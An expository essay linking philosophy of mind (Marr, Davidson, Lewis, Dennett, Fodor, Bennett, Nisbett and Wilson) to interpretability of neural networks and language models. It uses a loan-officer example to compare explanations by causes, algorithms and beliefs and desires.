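# Reading brains, reading neural networks, and explaining both by beliefs and desires

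## What it means to understand a person, a brain or a neural network

People usually explain someone's actions by what that person believes and wants. Neuroscientists explain behaviour by brain cells and the signals between them. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of computer science, try to do something similar for artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. How these kinds of explanation relate is an old question in the philosophy of mind. Artificial networks raise it in a new form, because their builders can read every number inside them but often still cannot explain a given output.

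Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. In one branch, a credit officer read the application and made the decision. In another, a neural network converted the same details into a risk score, which was high enough for the bank to refuse. An answer could describe physical causes, such as activity in the officer's brain or currents in a computer chip. It could describe the procedure, meaning which details counted and how the officer or the network combined them. Or it could give reasons, such as the officer's belief that the applicant already owed too much and her desire to spare the bank a loss. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a similar loan system as his running example. He holds that physical, mathematical and rational explanations are all legitimate, for both people and computers, although only one may be useful to a given person who asks.

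### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists often sort such answers with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational, covers what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and addition is right because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition mathematically, so no other operation would meet them all.

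The middle level, representation and algorithm, is how the register encodes numbers and the steps it follows to add them. It might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying where necessary. The bottom level, implementation, is the physical medium. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so knowing one leaves much unknown about the others. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had earlier listed four levels, with the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm separate from the hardware.

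An answer to the loan applicant in terms of brain cells or chips belongs on Marr's implementation level, and an account of the procedure belongs on the algorithmic level. The officer's reasons are harder to place. At Marr's top level, explaining why a system performs a computation means showing that the computation suits its task. As Zednik reads Marr, the loan network's computation does so because its mapping from application to score follows a real regularity between borrowers' circumstances and repayment. One could explain the officer's method in the same way, since people with heavy debts do default more often, but that explanation would not include what she believed and wanted when she refused this loan.

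### Reasons and causes

Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining people by beliefs, desires and intentions *folk psychology*. Each of these states is a *propositional attitude*, an attitude such as believing or wanting towards something that a sentence can state. A loan officer may believe that an applicant will default, fear it or, if she bears a grudge against her employer, hope for it. These attitudes have the same content but would lead us to expect different behaviour. On the standard view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), interpreting someone requires a grasp of attitudes, their contents and how they combine. The belief that the applicant will default leads to a refusal only when combined with a desire, such as the wish to protect the bank's money.

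Philosophers disagree about whether folk psychology also makes a claim about what is inside the head. Some think beliefs are inner items that cause behaviour. Others, including Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance", think attributing beliefs is mainly a way to predict behaviour and assumes little about the machinery. The philosopher Daniel Hutto points out that people often don't need to attribute beliefs in routine encounters, because they can rely on settled roles and rules. A customer who deposits a cheque, for example, can depend on what bank tellers generally do.

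A reason that justifies an action may not be the reason the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The expected fall in child obesity would justify the tax, but a corrupt minister might introduce it only because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, a file may support refusing a loan while the officer refuses it out of contempt for the applicant's neighbourhood. An officer can also act for a reason when nothing in the facts favours refusal, for example if she misreads the file and takes the applicant for a past defaulter. And an officer may be aware of two reasons and act on only one of them, so a complete list of the considerations in her mind would not reveal why she refused.

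Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a person's reason for acting is. An older view identifies it with a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire. Most philosophers now reject this, according to the encyclopedia, and many identify the reason with what the person believes, because the officer, for example, was thinking about the applicant's debts and not about her own opinions. The difference is small when explaining a refusal. Both accounts have to mention what she took to be true, and the older one is convenient because it also names what she wanted.

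Some causes of a decision are not reasons for it. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at one bank made in March 2016 on requests to restructure existing loans. The officers responded to recognised risk factors such as loan size and the borrower's credit rating, but their approvals also varied by officer and time of day. For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was about 36 per cent before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between 1 and 2 p.m. Worse requests at midday are unlikely to explain the drop, because an electronic system distributed the cases and later repayment showed no matching pattern over the day.

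Baer and Schnall attribute the dip to fatigue. This explanation is less certain, because the study was observational and the bank kept no record of breaks. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a 2025 study of nurses who rate the urgency of calls, did not find the effect. But the distinction between reasons and causes does not depend on fatigue. If the time of day affected the outcome at all, it was one of the causes of some refusals, and hardly any officer would give it as her reason.

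### Neurons, units and language models

A physical account of the officer's decision would begin with neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. A neuron receives signals from many other cells, and when their combined effect is strong enough, it sends a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse, along its fibre. At a *synapse*, the junction with another cell, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes that cell more or less likely to spike. Marr estimated that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as neurons. He assigned spikes and synapses to the implementation level, and he urged extreme caution in inferring an algorithm from them, especially before one knows what the system has to compute.

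An artificial neural network also consists of many simple connected parts, but these do arithmetic. A *unit* takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights, *b* a constant also set by training, and *a* the unit's *activation*, which other units take as an input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each application. Developers choose the general design and the training data, such as the records of earlier borrowers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Zednik imagines that a loan network trained this way might come to sort applicants into categories resembling "honest" or "foolhardy". Such a category need not correspond to any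 single weight, and because the weights interact non-linearly, even someone who knew all of them could hardly predict the effect of changing one.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model, a very large network, processes text. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts that list based on the tokens before it, so "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it, for example with human ratings of its answers. They also train some models to write a *chain of thought*, which is text that leads up to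 the answer.

Engineers know the hardware, the arithmetic and the training objective of a language model, but Keller and Eisenmann stress that many of its abilities still come as a surprise. The training objective does allow some predictions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 occurs more often in text. The researchers had expected an effect of this kind from the nature of next-token prediction, without looking at the model's weights.

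Researchers disagree about where a network's weights belong on Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues place them on the implementation level, like neurons in a brain. Keller and Eisenmann reserve that level for the hardware and treat the network's matrix arithmetic as its algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines implementation broadly enough to cover "a physical or software medium". The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it can mislead. In Keller and Eisenmann's sense, every developer knows the algorithm of a language model, but nobody can simply read off the arithmetic the procedure by which a particular trained network comes to rate an applicant as risky.

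### Probes and interventions

Much research on that procedure relies on probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to recover information from a network's activations. Zednik describes how Hupkes and colleagues (2018) used probes on networks that evaluate sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. After reading the 3, a network that works out each bracket as it closes should hold the value −1, while one that keeps a running total, changing the signs as it goes, should hold 6. The probes' readings fitted the running total better.

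A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

To find out what information a network uses, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change an internal state and observe the effect. The simplest kind, ablation, switches off some units, much as a brain lesion removes tissue. In activation patching, a more refined kind, researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin", and repeat that run with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If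 "Paris" becomes much more probable, the component carries information that helps produce the answer.

Neuroscientists also intervene on brains, using drugs, brain stimulation and optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light. Both kinds of intervention serve what Millière and Buckner call mechanistic explanation, which describes a system's parts and how their causal interactions produce its behaviour. They add that researchers have enough control over artificial networks to edit patterns spread across many units, whereas a lesion or an ablation only removes something.

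### Transparent to whom, and about what

Zednik follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling a system opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role, so a network that scores loan applications can be transparent to a bank teller and opaque to an engineer. The teller needs to know in what format to enter a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to learn which facts about him counted, and European law may entitle him to an answer. A regulator may ask whether a foreign place of birth raised the score, and if it did, an engineer may ask which internal variables to change.

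The available tools matter too. Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading models withhold the weights, so outsiders can often study only behaviour. Behaviour can be enough for some questions. A regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth and compare the scores without seeing the weights.

The claim that human brains are more transparent than artificial networks is therefore incomplete without a specified observer, question and set of tools. It may be a claim about structure, meaning that someone with equally complete data on both would find a brain easier to decipher. Millière and Buckner describe both as black boxes, a label that doesn't imply that either is more transparent.

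It may instead be a claim about access, which depends heavily on who is examining the model. A developer can read every weight and activation and can rerun the same application with one number altered. Nobody can do that with a credit officer. An outsider who can only type questions into a proprietary model has much less access than the developer, and Ku and colleagues compare this position to that of psychologists before modern neuroscience.

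Many people who find humans more transparent probably do so because they already know how to interpret people, by talking to them and attributing beliefs and desires, without deciphering the brain. An applicant who learns that the officer thought he was too deeply in debt has an explanation he can use, though he has learned nothing about her neurons. This advantage would remain even if brains were far harder to decipher than any artificial network. But it depends on the officer's account being accurate, and the hour-to-hour variation that Baer and Schnall found suggests that even an honest account can omit part of what produced the decision.

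## Explaining people by what they believe and want, from 1963

A credit officer may have two motives for refusing a loan, such as worry about the applicant's debts and contempt for his neighbourhood, but act on only one. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the motive she acted on from the one she merely had.

### Reasons as causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it for that reason is causal. His paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), defines a *primary reason* as a "pro attitude" towards some kind of action, such as wanting to do it or feeling obliged to, together with a belief that the act in question is of that kind. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise for some other reason.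 In Davidson's view, he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight only if that desire and belief caused him to do it.

Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an act by placing it in a familiar pattern, not by causing it. When we learn that a driver who raises his arm is approaching a turn and ought to signal, we understand the movement as a signal. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions like this. But a driver who is approaching a turn and ought to signal might raise his arm to wave to a friend, so the pattern alone doesn't tell us why he raised it. Davidson argued that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative to causation to explain the difference, though he had no proof that nothing else could. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making the causal view dominant again, so that many now regard it as obvious. Philosophers who think the officer's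 reason was what she believed, rather than her state of believing it, can still accept that the state was a cause.

One objection was that causes require laws, and no law connects officers' having certain beliefs with their refusing loans. Davidson replied with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Some law covers the two events, but it is stated in other terms. In the same way, the officer's belief could cause her refusal under a law stated only in terms of physical or neurological events.

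Davidson later argued that no strict laws can connect mental and physical descriptions. To attribute beliefs to someone, an interpreter has to find that person largely consistent and rational, and physical theory has no such requirement. He still held that each mental event is a physical event. But if he is right about the laws, a neuroscientist with a complete record of the officer's brain could find only rough correlations with her beliefs, not an exact rule for inferring her beliefs from the record.

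Causing an act is also not enough to make a desire the reason for it. In an essay from 1974, Davidson imagines that Oedipus is hurrying along a road to kill his father when an old man blocks his way. Oedipus kills the old man to get on with his plan, not knowing the man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused him to kill his father, but it was not his reason for killing the old man. The desire and belief have to cause the act "in the right way", perhaps through a chain of reasoning, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

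### What one act reveals

Even if the right belief and desire did cause an act, an observer has to work out what they were. This is difficult for very simple acts. Suppose that a woman carries an umbrella whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of rain as she believes it to be, *L* is how much she dislikes getting wet, and *c* is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Let *c* be 2. If *L* is 10, carrying the umbrella shows that *p* is above 0.2. If *L* is 4, it shows that *p* is above 0.5. Someone who sees her leave with the umbrella can't tell whether she thinks rain likely or just hates getting wet. The act fixes neither the belief nor the desire, and excludes only combinations whose product is 2 or less.

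A second choice can help to separate them. Suppose she leaves the umbrella at home but pays 0.30 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains. On average she expects to get back *p*, so if she is betting to make money, *p* is at least 0.3. She leaves the umbrella only if *p* × *L* is at most 2, so *L* is at most about 6.7. If she had carried the umbrella and turned down the bet, the same reasoning would put *p* at 0.3 or less and *L* at about 6.7 or more. The bet helps because its value to her depends on *p* but not on *L*. The calculation assumes that she values small sums in proportion to their size, doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and held the same view of the weather when she made both choices.

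The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey found a more general method, which doesn't assume that people value money in proportion to its amount. In Davidson's example, a person is offered two options. One gives her 1,000 dollars if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other swaps these outcomes. If she has no preference between the options, she must think rain exactly as likely as not, since otherwise she would prefer the one more likely to give her the money. An observer can then use an event she thinks has an even chance of happening to measure her values. If she likes getting *B* for certain just as much as an even chance of *A* or *C*, then she values *B* midway between them. Once the observer knows her values, he can work out from her other choices how likely she thinks other events are.

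Davidson spent several years testing versions of this theory on people. In one experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects chose between every pair of options in a small set and did the same in later sessions, with no feedback. The options were complex enough that subjects could not remember their earlier choices. At first some people chose in circles, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. After six sessions all of them were close to consistent. The act of choosing had changed their later choices, so a theory that assumes fixed beliefs and values could not predict those choices accurately.

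Davidson also found, unexpectedly, that the circles almost disappeared when he combined each person's choices from all sessions and counted the option chosen more often as the one the person really preferred. He concluded that observers can easily interpret choices as consistent, for example by treating an odd choice as a slip. He also thought that they have to do this to some extent, because a preference makes sense only against a background of coherent attitudes. This weakens the evidence that a successful interpretation provides, because some of the order that an interpreter finds in a person's behaviour comes from the interpreter's own method.

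### Davidson's interpreter and Lewis's Karl

The observer of the umbrella at least understands what the woman says, but Davidson also considered an interpreter who does not know the speaker's language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he rules out starting from detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, since these are part of what the interpreter has to discover. The interpreter's evidence is how the speaker behaves and in what surroundings. According to Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, this includes facts about which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances.

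Belief and meaning are then as hard to separate as belief and desire were in the umbrella case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". He may mean green, or he may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and correct by the interpreter's own standards. More than one interpretation may still fit, but Davidson regards this as harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, provided the interpreter keeps to one scheme.

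David Lewis posed a similar problem but supplied far more data. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the history of every particle in his body and how his physical states depend on one another. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the facts make it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires. He did not intend this as a practical method for studying people.

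His answer uses six principles, which he regards as a tidied-up version of common sense. One requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility. The way Karl moves should have the best expected result of all the ways he could have moved, given what he believes and wants. The umbrella rule is a simple example. Another principle, Lewis's version of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had his evidence and upbringing. The other four concern the structure of Karl's language and how it relates to his beliefs and desires. For example, Karl should generally try to speak the truth, and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

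These principles work together. Suppose that Karl carries the umbrella and *c* is 2. A believed chance of 0.25 with a dislike of 10 would explain this, and so would a believed chance of 0.6 with a dislike of 4, since the products, 2.5 and 2.4, both exceed *c*. But if Karl has just heard a reliable forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain, the second interpretation is more charitable.

Lewis's preferred method starts by using the physical facts as a record of Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has encountered, rather than by searching his brain for beliefs. Complete data about a brain would therefore not be enough to interpret its owner without principles that connect physical facts with beliefs and desires. Lewis takes those principles from the ordinary practice of explaining people. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), he admitted that he had stated the problem too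 individualistically, as though only facts about Karl himself mattered.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too heavily on language and neglected the evidence from people's other behaviour. He was also less willing to accept rival interpretations. He accepted that some vagueness would remain where no interpretation fits every principle perfectly. But if someone proved that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that a principle was missing from the list. He called this a "credo" and offered no proof of it in the paper.

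### How observers combine the evidence

Psychologists have built models of how ordinary observers reason this way, using Bayes' rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Suppose an observer starts with four equally likely hypotheses about the woman with the umbrella: *p* is either 0.25 or 0.6, and *L* is either 4 or 10. The four products are 1, 2.4, 2.5 and 6. When she takes the umbrella, the observer can drop the hypothesis with a product of 1 and give each of the others a probability of one third. The probability that *p* is 0.6 rises from one half to two thirds, and so does the probability that *L* is 10. If the observer then learns that she trusts a forecast of 25 per cent, the only hypothesis left is that *p* is 0.25 and *L* is 10. Real models are less strict, and usually assume that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes.

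Chris Baker and colleagues tested such a model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). They showed people animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck on a campus where a building hid one of the parking places. In a typical scene, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks round the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers infer that he wanted a third kind of food, Mexican, and thought its truck might be behind the building. The model makes the same inference, because the detour would waste effort if he had other preferences or expectations.

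The model's ratings of the student's beliefs and desires closely matched the average human ratings. Simplified versions of the model, and rules based only on the student's movements, matched them less well. This is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires jointly and assume that others act fairly efficiently. The experiment could not test whether people's inferences are true, because the student was an animated figure with no beliefs or desires.

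### Stances and real patterns

If people can usefully attribute beliefs to an animated figure, perhaps such attributions imply little about what is inside it. Daniel Dennett developed a view of this kind from 1971 onwards. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed. Anyone can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

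The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer can seldom calculate what its circuits will do, but can ask what a good player who wanted to win would do in its position. Dennett describes the prediction in steps, which also apply to the credit officer:

1. Decide to treat her as a rational agent.
2. Work out what she ought to believe, given her situation and what she has seen. The file in front of her records three missed payments, so she presumably believes that the applicant missed them.
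3. Work out what she ought to want. Her job gives her an interest in avoiding losses.
4. Predict that she will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. She will probably refuse.

The second and third steps resemble Lewis's principle of charity, and the fourth resembles his use of expected utility. None of these steps requires information about the officer's brain.

Critics complained that this makes beliefs useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. He used pictures of black and white bands with varying amounts of random noise. If a picture has 900 dots, each black or white, a complete list needs 900 binary digits. If the picture consists of regular bands with nine dots wrong, a description can give the rule for the bands and list the exceptions. Ten binary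 digits can give the position of any dot, so the exceptions take about 90. The rule adds a little more, but the description is still far shorter than the complete list. If half the dots were wrong at random, knowing about the bands would save nothing.

According to Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires works in a similar way. It summarises a great deal of behaviour with some errors, and someone who refused to use it would miss a real pattern. He also accepted that two observers could adopt different summaries with different errors, and that there may be no further fact that settles which is right.

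### Fodor's argument from success

Jerry Fodor drew a stronger conclusion from success in prediction. He argued that the best explanation for it is that common-sense psychology is largely true. On this view, people have inner states with the contents we attribute to them, and these states cause what they do. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he gives an example in which a stranger telephones from Arizona to invite him to lecture. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will be on, and the caller can then predict that he will walk out of a particular airport days later. No available physical theory of Fodor's body could make that prediction.

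Dennett's paper describes a range of opinion about beliefs, which Goedecke summarises in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. At one end, Fodor thinks that beliefs correspond to physical items in the brain. Dennett and Davidson think that beliefs are real but don't match individual items. At the other end, Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace the idea of belief altogether.

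Fodor's argument has some force against Churchland, since a thoroughly false theory would be unlikely to predict so much. It has less force against Dennett, who agrees that the predictions succeed. The caller's prediction requires that Fodor's later movements depend reliably on what he was told and what he wants. Many internal arrangements could produce that dependence, and only some of them contain a separate item for each belief.

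### Bennett's condition

If the intentional stance requires only that a system be predictable, it seems to apply to almost anything. We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks that this description is false but that philosophers can learn something from it. The switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it reaches 70, and this one mechanical rule covers every case that the wanting and thinking were meant to explain.

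Bennett therefore proposes that we may explain a system's behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites a set of cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A chameleon that catches a fly seems to want the fly and to know how to get it. But if one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most people would decide that they had credited the chameleon with too much. By contrast, another animal might hunt rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and run, dig, swim or keep still as the situation requires. In each case the animal has evidence that something it can do will get it food, and does it, even though no sensation or movement is common to all the cases.

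Bennett's condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found it. It is also a matter of degree, which makes it hard to apply to a complicated system, because one has to decide how varied the cases can be before they no longer count as falling under one rule. The loan example is fairly clear. If a bank's software refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, saying that it "wants to protect the bank" adds nothing to this rule. An officer who protects the bank by checking a suspicious signature, telephoning an employer, asking for a guarantor or refusing the loan would meet the condition, since only her aim connects these acts.

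Bennett adds that even a complicated pattern might be a coincidence. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for its own reason. By chance, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments use a ward system. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of all of them, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give any reason to expect that he will hate the next such city. An animal's goal explains its behaviour only if it is no accident that so many mechanisms serve that goal. Evolution could be the reason they do, and so could an ability to learn from experience. Either would give us reason to expect the animal to pursue food in ways we have not yet seen.

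Unlike Davidson, Bennett doesn't insist that such explanations are causal, and he doubts that the question of whether they are is definite enough to be worth asking. But the question does seem to matter for the officer with two motives. Both motives fit her refusal into an intelligible pattern, so identifying the one she acted on takes more than finding a pattern.

### Why the practice works on people

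People make these attributions quickly and often successfully. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, warns against confusing this ability with any one explanation of it. People show that they have the ability when they talk about beliefs and predict one another, but this doesn't establish how they do it. Three explanations have been especially influential, and each gives a different reason to trust or distrust these attributions when the mind is unlike a human one.

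According to the *theory-theory*, people rely on a largely unspoken theory of how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions are connected. Some psychologists think that children build this theory from evidence, while others think that much of it is innate. The observer does not need to resemble the person she is observing. The theory should work on an octopus to the extent that its generalisations are true of octopuses, and an observer who found that the octopus wanted unusual things, or remembered very little, could revise the theory.

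*Simulation theory*, developed by Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, holds that people use their own minds as models of other minds. To predict what the officer will do, I imagine having her file and her job, make the decision as if I were in her position, and attribute that decision to her. I need to know little about how minds work, because mine is the same kind as hers. To simulate an octopus, I could pretend to want crabs, but I could not easily pretend to weigh evidence or make choices differently. Simulation should therefore become less accurate as the other mind becomes less like mine, and its mistakes should make that mind seem more human than it is.

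Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols suggested a way to test between these two accounts. If people wrongly predict how others will act in a situation, but would act the same way as those others if they were in it, they are probably using a mistaken theory, because a proper simulation would have reproduced the behaviour. Defenders of simulation can reply that the observer imagined the situation badly, so single experiments have rarely settled the matter. Many researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation.

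Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki put more weight on how people become easier to predict by training, correcting and imitating one another, which Zawidzki calls *mindshaping*. Children learn that someone who says "I'll be there at three" is expected to turn up, and that someone who claims to believe something should act accordingly, while adults who don't do these things have to explain themselves.

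This affects Fodor's argument from success. His caller did not have to infer his plan, because Fodor had announced it and had reason to keep his word. The caller therefore succeeded partly because people make commitments and keep them. The officer is similarly predictable, because her bank has taught her which facts to consider and expects her to justify her refusals by them.

On this account, how well we can predict a mind unlike ours should depend on its training as well as its structure. A dog raised among people should be easier to interpret than a wild octopus. Even a machine with very different internals might be fairly predictable if people had trained it to meet their expectations. But its good behaviour in familiar situations would be weak evidence that it reasons as humans do, and our predictions might fail in situations its training did not cover.

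### Prediction and cause

All three accounts are open to the objection that an attribution can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about its cause. Suppose that a woman never reads the weather forecast, but her husband puts her umbrella in her bag whenever it gives more than a 40 per cent chance of rain. Her neighbour wrongly explains why she takes the umbrella by her belief that it may rain and her wish to stay dry, yet for months he correctly predicts when she will take it.

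The neighbour could test this by telling her one morning, out of her husband's hearing, that the forecast had improved. If his explanation is right, she will leave the umbrella behind, and she would be surprised to learn that she had it. An explanation by belief and desire does more than summarise past behaviour, because it also implies that the person would act differently if she learned something new or wanted something else. When such predictions repeatedly come true in varied circumstances, coincidence is unlikely, and it is reasonable to conclude that the behaviour depends on what the person believes and wants.

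That conclusion is causal but limited. We learn from it what kinds of change would alter the behaviour, but not which brain states are involved or how they produce the act, so someone who accepts it can still side with either Fodor or Dennett. It also doesn't fully answer Davidson's question, which was about the reason for a single act. The bank might compare the officer's earlier decisions and find that she refuses heavily indebted applicants wherever they live, and that she refuses applicants from the neighbourhood she despises even when they have hardly any debt. Both motives would then influence her decisions in general. But an applicant who has large debts and lives in that neighbourhood still wouldn't know whether she refused him because of his debts, his neighbourhood or both.

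He could ask her. She knows things about the decision that her past record doesn't contain, and people usually state their reasons without collecting evidence about themselves. Davidson thought this kind of self-knowledge was normal, but that it could fail when someone has two motives and likes only one of them. In his example, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The man may sincerely but mistakenly say that he did it out of mercy.

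## Whether people know their own reasons, from 1977

Davidson's poisoner is wrong about his motive because he prefers one of his two motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people also go wrong about their reasons when they have nothing to hide. They reviewed earlier experiments, added several of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes by which they judge, choose and solve problems. In their view, someone who explains her own choice works out what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, rather than observing what produced her choice. The idea has been very influential, and writers on AI regulation now cite it when they discuss how fully a machine's decisions should have to be explained.

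### The stockings

In the best-known experiment, interviewers in a shop said they were conducting a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, people gave sensible-sounding reasons, such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In another survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the garment on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes.

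People missed other influences too. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

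People also made the opposite mistake, reporting an influence where there was none. In an experiment with 90 students, some watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. Of these, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, said how such details would affect them, and made the same mistakes as the readers.

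The two groups' average answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall perfectly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations with the true effects were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better or worse.

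Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common theories, which happen to be right about what makes people seem intelligent. An accurate report therefore shows that someone has observed her own thinking only if it is more accurate than the report of an outsider who knows just the general situation. The same applies to experts. Stockbrokers can say, to some extent, how they weigh the facts about a company, but they may simply remember how their teachers told them to do it. A credit officer who says that she refused a loan because of the applicant's debts may also be stating her bank's policy, even if she is right.

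Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about what they are attending to, feeling and planning. They called this knowledge of mental *content* and thought that people confuse it with knowledge of mental *process*. For example, an acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he couldn't say how that name had come to him.

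### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson saw some of the weaknesses. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been a small influence that settled a close choice, in which case people could have been right that something else mattered more.

Other psychologists soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also criticised the statistics of the counsellor experiment, and a reanalysis of its data found signs that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Part of the problem was that the original analysis compared group averages, which remove whatever was distinctive about each reader. The close match between readers and observers shows that the two groups shared a theory,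 but not whether one reader knew how her own judgment differed from another's.

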